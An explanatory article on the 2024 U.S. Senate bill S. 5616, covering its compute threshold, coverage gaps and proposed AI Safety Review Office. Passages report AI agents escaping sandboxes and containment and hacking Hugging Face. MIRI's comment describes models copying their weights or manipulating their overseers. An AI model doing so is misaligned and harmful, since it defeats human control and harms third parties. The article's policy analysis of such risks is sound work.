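# The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 and its proposed AI Safety Review Office

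## Where the bill came from and what it proposes

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616) was a U.S. Senate bill that would have let the federal government stop the release of a very large AI model. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have held this power, and could have used it only against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, introduced the bill on 19 December 2024. His four cosponsors were Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, and independent Angus King of Maine. The Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed when the 118th Congress ended about two weeks after Romney introduced it.

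### Frontier models and the fear of weapons

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. In 2024 these were mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code in response to users' requests. A developer trains such a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its output is good. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it in advance, while nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until training is over. The bill's threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

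The usual shorthand for the risks in the bill is "CBRN and cyber". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Cyber risks range from malicious software to automated attacks on computer networks. The worst of these weapons may have stayed rare partly because few people know how to make them, and the worry is that others could learn from a model that can explain the steps and correct mistakes. The extra ability a model gives a person, compared with what they could do without it, is usually called "uplift".

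### The September 2023 hearing

Romney and his cosponsors cite one hearing by name in the bill's findings, held on 19 September 2023 by the Senate's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight. Hassan chaired it, and Romney was the senior Republican. The U.S. Senate's transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that both senators had largely made up their minds about the danger. Romney put himself among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, and Hassan agreed that the downsides worried her more.

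All three witnesses had worked on technology in government. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the American bioweapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists, and officials at the time thought a smaller one could not work. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with only a handful of trained people, and failed, but completed many of the steps. Allen said that gene-editing tools have since made it possible for amateurs to modify viruses.

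The legal argument came from Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works largely for the government. Alstott thought existing agencies could handle most AI. The Transportation Department, for example, has authority over self-driving cars, and the health department over medical uses. But he told the senators that if an AI would predictably get millions of people killed, there was "no part of government that has clear authorities and responsibility for addressing that". Allen had a similar gap in mind when he contrasted a program that recognises cats, which existing rules cover, with a chatbot that will give advice on medicine, money and the design of nuclear submarines.

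Alstott wanted the government to monitor AI hardware, training and release. He asked for reports on large computing clusters, checks on the customers who use them, and security rules to protect models from theft. He also asked for independent assessments before and during training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, with the option of holding a model back. The bill has some counterpart to each of these proposals, but not to his two on gene synthesis, which would have required suppliers to vet their customers and screen long genetic sequences for dangerous ones.

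That omission matters because Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said screening DNA orders was probably a higher priority. He doubted that chatbots change much for biological weapons, saying the information barrier was already extremely low. Alstott thought information was the last real barrier. A person who knows how to build a nuclear bomb must still obtain fissile material, but a contagious disease multiplies in its victims' cells. An office that reviews AI models would guard against a fairly small part of the biological danger if Murdick is right, but against the part that is hardest to reverse if Alstott is right, since nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

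The hearing did not settle this. Alstott testified that existing AI could already assist with biological attacks, but when Hassan pressed him, he said researchers were still working out the size of the risk. RAND was then comparing teams with and without AI, and he had no results to share. Hassan cited a researcher who had told senators the week before that $800 and a few hours were enough to make Meta's model give instructions for a biological weapon. That is evidence that the model's safeguards were weak, but it does not show whether the instructions would have helped anyone.

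The witnesses also did not quite agree on a remedy. Allen thought a new agency, or a new organisation inside an existing one, was worth considering, and warned that the government was badly short of people who understood AI or biosecurity. Murdick wanted to begin by cataloguing the powers that agencies already had, and to start any new body small. Romney, a former chief executive, said senators would never manage to write the technical safeguards themselves, so they should put one person in charge and let that person hire experts. The bill takes roughly this approach, leaving a single Senate-confirmed official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, to work out the test, the red-teaming standards and the scoring rubrics after enactment.

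### From the executive order to the framework

Before Congress acted, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Cloud companies had to report when a foreign customer used their machines for a training run of that size, and anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for evaluating biological and cyber harms, and the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether a model's output could lead to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. It did not create a general power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

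The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. Biden had based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the law for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden had overreached by using it to regulate AI. The next president could also cancel the order with a signature. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that Donald Trump's campaign platform promised to do so. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

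On 16 April 2024, Romney, Reed, Moran and King wrote to the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI, Charles Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, and urged Congress to consider a "permanent framework" against extreme risks. They added that this framework would accompany efforts on fraud, bias, privacy and other issues, not replace them. King's office published the letter with its press release, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

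In much of the letter, the senators argue for taking the weapons threat seriously. They quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had testified that a small group working in secret with strong enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. They also cited researchers at Carnegie Mellon, RAND and Gryphon Scientific, and a study whose author had gotten a language model to give instructions for a dirty bomb. They partly accepted Murdick's objection, conceding that a dedicated person could already find much of this information online, but said the danger grows when one tool gathers it all for a non-expert who types simple questions. That fear is reasonable, but most of their evidence, as the senators describe it, concerns what a model can output. Showing that a would-be attacker gets further with a model than with a search engine requires a different kind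 of study.

The letter came with a two-page outline, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), which is held in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents. The framework covers the same three stages that Alstott had named, under the headings of hardware, development and deployment. The senators proposed licences for release but left open which agency would issue them. They listed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, to which the bill adds radiological risks.

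### The consultation

The sponsors asked for comments by 17 May 2024, according to Reed's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Two of the replies show how differently people read the two pages.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence, welcomed the framework but thought it too narrow. In MIRI's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a letter to Romney's office, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett pointed out that the senators had considered only people misusing a model. A model might also cause harm through its own behaviour, for instance by copying its weights to another computer or manipulating the people in charge of it. Because this could happen during training, MIRI wanted tests for it from that stage onward. It also asked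 for outside audits, because it thought AI companies should not assess themselves, and for a regulator free to adjust the compute threshold as training became more efficient. Little of this reached the bill. Its sponsors barred the Office from requiring tests for anything except CBRN and cyber risks, had developers run the tests themselves, and left changes to the compute threshold to Congress.

In AdvaMed's *Proposed Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (2024), the trade group's imaging division, which represents makers of medical scanners, supported the framework. It praised the limit to frontier models, which would leave the AI in medical devices alone. This is good evidence that the narrow scope kept a large industry from objecting. It is weaker evidence that the plan would work, since the division's members had nothing to lose by it.

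IBM objected to the whole approach. Its vice president for government affairs, Chris Padilla, told reporters in June that Washington should not license AI models and should instead hold developers and users liable in court for the harm they cause, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Padilla also defended open publication, arguing that many outside experts may find dangers in a system that a single company misses. By December the senators had dropped licensing from their plan. Moran said they had written the bill after hearing from the technology industry, government and others, but he did not say who had prompted which changes.

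Senate leaders had shown little interest in legislating on existential risk. Schumer's group issued its road map for AI legislation in May, and Roll Call found only one mention of existential risk in the road map and its accompanying material. Under the road map, AI bills would go through the ordinary committees. In June, Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

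### Introduction, contents and end

Romney introduced the bill on 19 December, the day after Congress passed the annual defence bill. The defence bill's pilot programmes for military AI were the first and probably the only AI provisions to get through the 118th Congress, as the law firm Mintz noted in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). Romney was about to retire, and with only two weeks before it expired, his bill had no realistic chance of becoming law.

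In the sponsors' joint release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, which Hassan's office posted, Romney hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. In April he had used the same phrase about the framework and had spoken of enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large"; in December he mentioned only national security. The bill's title, with its promise of American dominance, also emphasizes national strength, as does the release as a whole. Moran talked about a competitive edge over adversaries, Reed about keeping pace with technology and Hassan about American leadership in responsible AI. This emphasis was presumably meant to appeal to the Republicans who were about to take over the White House and the Senate, though the sponsors had paired safety with competitiveness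 from the start.

The bill regulates a covered model from development to release. While building the model, the developer must red-team it, by having testers try to make it do harm, and must follow the government's cybersecurity standards. Before release, the developer runs a test designed by the Office, which the sponsors called a "take-home test", then notifies the Under Secretary and submits the results. The Under Secretary may open a review, and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. If the review finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced the CBRN and cyber risks, the Under Secretary may prohibit release; otherwise the developer can release the model. A developer can respond to a prohibition by asking for another review or appealing to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill also places separate duties on chip sellers, cloud companies and the owners of very large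 data centres, and it enforces all these requirements with fines and prison terms.

The bill never received a committee hearing. The unofficial tracker Congress Docket lists only its introduction and its referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, both on 19 December. The bill's proposed permanent rules lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the same day Romney left the Senate. Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January, which ended the temporary rules too.

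None of the four remaining sponsors appears to have reintroduced the bill. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023, revived the idea of federal testing on 29 September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 in the U.S. Senate. The Energy Department would host their testing programme, as FedScoop reported in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. They introduced the bill as Trump was turning away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety.

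## Which models and developers are covered

Most of the bill's duties fall on people who build or release a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model". Section 3 of the text printed by the U.S. Senate sets three tests, and a model must meet all of them to be covered. Its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations. It must be either general-purpose or built to give output on one of five subjects: cyber capabilities, biology, chemistry, nuclear development and radioactive materials. And it must be "accessible to users in the United States".

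### The line at 10^26 operations

The sponsors took their figure from Biden's executive order, as they acknowledged in the 2024 framework. A common rule of thumb for judging its size is that training a large language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (or weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. When the model makes a prediction, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six per weight per token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters.

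A model with a trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would only just qualify:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

A modern AI chip can perform around 10^15 operations a second in theory. In practice it might reach 40% of that, because it is often idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips. At that rate, 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take 29 days.

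The bill does not fully specify how to count the computing used to train a model. It refers to "operations" without specifying what kind, although its definition of a large data centre refers to "integer or floating-point operations". Many chips can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two developers who run the same chips for the same number of days could fall on opposite sides of the threshold if they use different number formats. "Total quantity of compute power" most naturally includes later rounds of training as well as the long initial run. The text does not settle whether it also includes computing used to generate training data with another model, or computing spent on a run that was abandoned halfway and restarted. The Under Secretary has no express power to write counting rules.

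### General-purpose and specialised models

The bill describes a general-purpose model as "able to complete a variety of downstream tasks", which is true of every well-known chatbot. This test probably excludes very large models with a single harmless use, such as making video. The exclusion may come to matter because Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computing used to build AI models, thinks the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo, from Google, probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, which is a tenth of the bill's threshold.

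The alternative test, for models designed around biology, chemistry and the other listed fields, covers almost no models. A specialised model must still exceed 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI found no biology models above even 10^25 when it searched in 2025. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, but the sponsors did not include it in the bill. A program for redesigning viruses could be very dangerous and still fall outside the bill, because such programs take so little computing to train.

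### Access in the United States

Read literally, the access test does not cover a model until its developer releases it, because ordinary users cannot reach it before then. But the bill calls for red-teaming during training and an official test before release. Both duties apply only to covered models, so on this reading neither would apply until after release.

A court would probably avoid this by reading "accessible" to include models that the developer means to release. It might also treat the company's own employees as "users in the United States", so that the bill would cover a model once staff started using it. Either reading would keep the main scheme working, but only the second would cover a model that the company uses internally and never releases. The drafters could have made clear whether the bill covers such models by adding a few words.

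The bill would also not cover an American company that offered a model only to customers abroad, even though a foreign attacker could use that model against the United States. This gap is probably small in practice, because few companies would give up their home market to avoid a 90-day review.

### Developers and fine-tuners

A covered developer is any individual or organisation that "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. The definition sets no minimum revenue or amount of work. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often to suit it to one line of business, and it can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model.

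If a large company publishes the weights of a covered model and a small firm fine-tunes it to draft insurance letters, the small firm has arguably made a covered model of its own, because the total training compute still exceeds 10^26 operations. The firm would have to red-team the model and take cybersecurity measures. If it offered the tool to customers, it would also have to run the official test and notify the Under Secretary.

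The bill has reason to include fine-tuners, because further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and a specialist could add knowledge of pathogens that the original developer had deliberately left out. But the bill could have covered these cases without covering the insurance firm. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI reported in 2025 that regulators there seemed unlikely to cover fine-tuned versions separately unless the changes "significantly modify" the risk. The bill has no such condition, which is hard to reconcile with its opening declaration that new requirements should not keep new entrants out of the industry.

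### Deployment and internal use

Under the bill, to "deploy" a covered model means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it openly. Offering a model through a chatbot presumably counts, since outsiders get access even though the weights stay on the company's servers. A company's in-house use of its own model is not deployment, regardless of scale or purpose. Neither is the theft or escape of a model, because deployment has to be an action by the developer.

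Incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show what this leaves out. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of containment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to hold it. OpenAI also attributed the pause, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy.

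In a second escape, on 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Only external deployment counts as deployment under the bill. OpenAI would not have had to submit the research model for review, and the Under Secretary could not have ordered the pause, because the power to prohibit covers only deployment.

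Leaving out internal use made sense for a bill about terrorists and hostile governments, because a company has relatively few employees and can vet them. But the attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack, one of the risks the bill is supposed to reduce, and it did not need a malicious customer.

Companies may also keep their most capable models internal for months before releasing them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in December 2026, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, that Anthropic had disclosed three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next generation. A review at release would come after much of that work. The 2024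 framework would have required developers to notify the regulator before starting a training run, but the sponsors dropped this requirement, so the Office might not learn in time that such a model existed.

### How many models are above the line

In a December 2024 release posted by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the sponsors said the bill was limited to models that were "still yet to be developed". This was true for about two months, until xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The model was very likely already in training when the senators made their statement.

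By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labelled that figure speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model for its time, had an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. Several important models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate, so more than two models may have exceeded 10^26.

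| Model | Estimated training operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| GLM-4-Plus (China) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Probably not |

Estimates of the computing used to train a model are rough. Where a developer has not published enough detail, Epoch AI often infers the figure from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose figures it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could demand the real figures from developers, but outsiders have to rely on estimates to work out whom the bill would cover.

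Figures for the end of 2026 are mainly projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high one of 80. The middle projection rises to 235 by 2030. Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that other models would trail it roughly as they have in the past. It counted a model and its later refinements once, so the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share one initial training run, count as one model. The bill has no such rule, so the Office could face many more than 30 models if every fine-tuned version is covered separately.

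Recent evidence suggests that there may be fewer original models than Epoch AI projected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out that earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before. That pattern would have put GPT-5 at around 10^27 operations, but OpenAI broke it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the training that follows the initial run.

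"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may have more models above 10^26. But if they have reduced their training compute in the same way, the total number of models above 10^26 is probably closer to Epoch AI's low scenario of 10 than to its middle one.

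### Compute against capability

The main advantage of a compute threshold is still that developers can apply it in advance, and a regulator can check the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. A definition based on capability would require tests and agreement on what the scores mean, and a developer might not learn of its legal duties until the model was nearly finished. Compute also tracks capability to some extent, since models trained with more compute have generally done better on standard tests.

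Measuring a model's ability directly is also getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that specialises in evaluating AI systems. A law that depended entirely on such measurements would have the same problems.

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act uses compute to select models, then has developers test the selected models for dangerous capabilities. This is sensible, but some selection mistakes are much worse than others. A compute threshold that includes a harmless model wastes its developer's time and money on a test, while one that excludes a dangerous model means nobody has to test it.

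Changes in how companies train models have made the second mistake more likely. Epoch AI estimates that when European legislators drafted the AI Act, the initial stage of training, called pre-training, accounted for 90 to 99% of the computing used to train a model. More computing at that stage meant a larger model and more data, and usually a more capable model. Developers now rely much more on other methods, and legal definitions often leave out the computing those methods use. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. A developer could distil a covered model into another that took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the smaller model would probably fall outside the bill even if it kept much of the larger one's knowledge of chemistry.

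Reasoning models pose a different problem because they work through a question at length before answering. This improves the answer but uses computing power after training has ended, when the bill no longer counts it. These models also get extra training through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed how much this later training can add. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to set shared limits using pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

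Kaplan's figures, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. This is only indirect evidence against the bill's threshold, because pre-training loss is not a count of operations and the bill would presumably count the operations used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also ran its index with differing test settings. Still, an office that estimated danger from the size of the initial run would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as more dangerous than o3.

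McCandlish's disclosure bears on the bill more directly because it concerns the 10^26 figure in the bill's text. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI to speed up that research. He also argued that reliance on the 10^26 figure had kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same figure, and according to Pho, state officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

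A fixed compute threshold could quickly become less useful. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that improvements found in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. Both numbers are speculative. If they are right, training an equally capable model would then take about 10^26 operations, right at the bill's threshold, and any further improvement would take it below. A fixed threshold may therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability but not the models that match it a year later with less compute. This is a serious weakness for weapons risks, because instructions that would help someone make a pathogen are just as dangerous when they come from the later models.

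Defenders of the line could argue that the first model matters most because reviewing it gives the government warning and time to prepare. A few months can make a difference in patching software, but they help much less with diseases that have no vaccine.

Lowering the threshold would bring the cheaper models back in. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to IT之家, and McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes the proposal more credible than if it mainly burdened rivals. The drawback is the number of models a regulator would have to handle. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that even with a threshold of 10^26, a regulator would soon have to handle a great many models or keep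 raising the threshold.

The compute threshold may need to rise to keep the number of reviews manageable and fall to keep covering dangerous models, and a single number can't do both. A better design would probably use a lower threshold to select models for a short capability screen, and give the full test only to those that score high on it. Anthropic has likewise proposed combining several measurements, including a model's final capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring.

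### Who can change the definition

The sponsors knew that the threshold would become outdated, so the bill instructs the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes to the definition of a covered model, "if any", at least once every two years, based on the ability of AI models to pose CBRN and cyber risks. Oddly, this instruction is all that subparagraph (B) contains, although its heading is "Alternate definition" and the main definition begins with "Except as provided in subparagraph (B)".

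The exception therefore does not let the Secretary change the threshold. The Secretary may recommend changes more often than every two years, but 10^26 stays in force until Congress passes another law. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed, it would grow about 21-fold in the two years between recommendations. If the bill had become law on the day Romney introduced it, the first recommendation would presumably have been due in December 2026, the month in which McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models were below the threshold.

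The bill requires the Secretary to identify when the definition is out of date but gives the Secretary no power to correct it. There is a case for leaving changes to Congress, since an agency could otherwise extend its own authority to thousands of companies by changing one number. But the bill could guard against that and still allow updates, either by letting the Under Secretary change the threshold within fixed limits or by having a recommended change take effect unless Congress rejected it.

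### Foreign open-weight models

An open-weight model has weights that its developer publishes for anyone to download. Many of the best come from China, and the bill does not exempt them. The bill defines a "person" as any individual or entity, regardless of nationality, so a Chinese company that posted a covered model where Americans could download it would be deploying it under the bill. The company would have to meet the same testing and notice requirements as OpenAI.

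Such a model might not cross the compute threshold. The Chinese models in Epoch AI's 2025 list were all below it, and the largest estimate among them, for GLM-4-Plus, was about a third of 10^26. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This gives Chinese developers a strong reason to economise on compute.

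Although open-weight models have used less computing power, they trailed the best closed models by only about four months in the first part of 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June. In a controlled test later that year, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If GLM 5.3 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as GLM-4-Plus probably was, the bill would not cover it, even though cyber risk is one of the few risks the bill lists.

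The bill leaves another gap for foreign models that do meet the threshold for coverage, because its definition allows only a developer to "deploy" a model. An American cloud company that downloaded the weights and rented out the model unchanged would not be a developer, since it had not trained or fine-tuned anything, and would not have to test the model. It could apparently keep offering the model even after the Under Secretary had prohibited the Chinese developer from deploying it. But an American company that fine-tuned the same model to refuse requests for weapons advice would become a covered developer and would have to test its safer version before offering it to anyone.

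## The AI Safety Review Office

Developers whose models met the definition would have dealt mainly with the new AI Safety Review Office. Section 4 of the U.S. Senate text gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to set up the office, which the Under Secretary would run.

### Why Commerce

The sponsors had not always settled on the Commerce Department. In the 2024 framework they listed four possible regulators and gave a brief argument for each:

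- An interagency body could draw on expertise from the whole government. The model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies.
- The Commerce Department already had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips.
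- The Energy Department knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information.
- A new agency could hire specialists and keep up with the technology. The senators thought the risks of frontier models did not fit neatly into any existing agency's remit.

The bill puts the Office in the Department of Commerce but gives it some features of the other options. Other agencies must lend it staff, as they might to an interagency body, and it can hire experts on special terms, as a new agency might. Other agencies also take part in reviews, but the Under Secretary alone decides, whereas the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States makes decisions jointly. Having one decision-maker is probably faster and makes it clear who is responsible for a bad decision.

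Commerce is a reasonable choice for a law that also regulates chip sellers, since the Bureau of Industry and Security already deals with them. It is less suited to judging weapons risks, because most of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons is in the Energy Department, where Hawley and Blumenthal put their testing programme in 2025. Commerce also exists largely to promote American business, so its Secretary would hear appeals from companies whose success is part of the department's mission.

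### Purposes, functions and staff

The Office has four purposes. It oversees the CBRN and cyber risks of covered models, leads other agencies in carrying out the law, evaluates whether models comply with it, and reports to Congress on unforeseen risks from advanced AI. The last purpose is much broader than the others because the bill does not limit it to covered models or to weapons. For example, the Office could study models that deceive their developers and warn Congress about them, but it could not require anyone to test for deception.

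The Under Secretary's five functions are to set up reporting procedures, issue standards, design the pre-deployment test, review models and write regulations. The standards cover how developers red-team their models and how chip sellers and cloud companies vet foreign customers.

The President appoints the Under Secretary with the Senate's consent, and the appointee must have "experience and expertise in national security". The bill does not require the Under Secretary to know about AI, but the staff must collectively have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The list omits chemistry, although chemical weapons are one of the five risks that the Office regulates. The Under Secretary may add other fields and would presumably add chemistry.

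Much of the weapons expertise would come on loan. The bill names eight bodies, each of which must send at least one employee for at least a year:

- the Department of Energy
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Department of Health and Human Services
- the Bureau of Industry and Security
- NIST
- the National Nuclear Security Administration
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
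- the National Security Agency

The President can add more agencies, which matters because the government's AI work has since spread to departments the sponsors did not name. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a plan for the Treasury to co-lead work on a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release.

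The bill requires the head of each "Executive agency" on the list to lend staff. It defines that term by citing section 1015 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, but the sponsors almost certainly meant section 105, which contains the definition. Even section 105 covers only whole departments and independent bodies, and five of the eight listed agencies are parts of larger departments. Officials would probably ignore the problem, because the list would make little sense if those five had no duty to lend staff, but a reluctant agency could use it as an excuse.

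Eight people on loan is a small number, but they could be more useful than eight new recruits because they would already hold security clearances and know whom to call at their home agencies. The government has already set up a similar group without a law. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce includes experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It was still expanding in May 2026. So agencies will cooperate on this work voluntarily, at least while their leaders support it.

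Section 4 lets the Under Secretary appoint, pay and remove up to 50 employees "without regard to title 5", the body of law that governs the civil service. The cap applies only to these positions. The Under Secretary could hire any number of other people through the ordinary process, as far as funding allowed. The special positions exist because ordinary federal hiring is slow and the standard pay scale is far below what AI companies offer. These employees would lack the usual civil service protections against dismissal, which is a drawback for a regulator, because an expert who thought a politically favoured model was too dangerous to release would have little job security.

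### Fifty million dollars

Section 10 authorises $50 million for the Office. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, which Congress would have had to appropriate in a separate law. Congress often appropriates less than it authorises.

The section also does not specify a year, so the $50 million appears to be a total rather than an annual budget. If each of the 50 specialists cost $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, they alone would cost $15 million a year and use up the $50 million in a little over three years. The Office would also need ordinary staff and secure premises. The bill saves the Office one large expense by making developers run the test themselves, since testing a frontier model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power.

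### A year to write the rules

Most of the bill's deadlines run from the date of enactment, but a few run from the date the Secretary establishes the Office. The table shows deadlines as time from enactment, assuming the Secretary takes the full 180 days to establish the Office.

| Latest date | What is due | Responsible official |
|---|---|---|
| Day 180 | The Office itself | Secretary of Commerce |
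| Day 360 | Organisation chart and mission statement, to Congress | Under Secretary |
| One year | Reporting procedures, red-teaming standards, know-your-customer standards, the test and the regulations | Under Secretary |
| One year | Scoring rubrics for the test, to Congress | Under Secretary |
| One year | Report to Congress on advice and technical help for developers | Director of NIST |
| About 18 months | Report to Congress on the Office's activities and challenges | Under Secretary |
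| Every year | Report to Congress on activities, with the number and outcomes of reviews | Under Secretary |
| At least every two years | Recommended changes, if any, to the definition of a covered model, to Congress | Secretary of Commerce |
| Three years, then at least every two years | Study of unforeseen risks, to Congress | Under Secretary |

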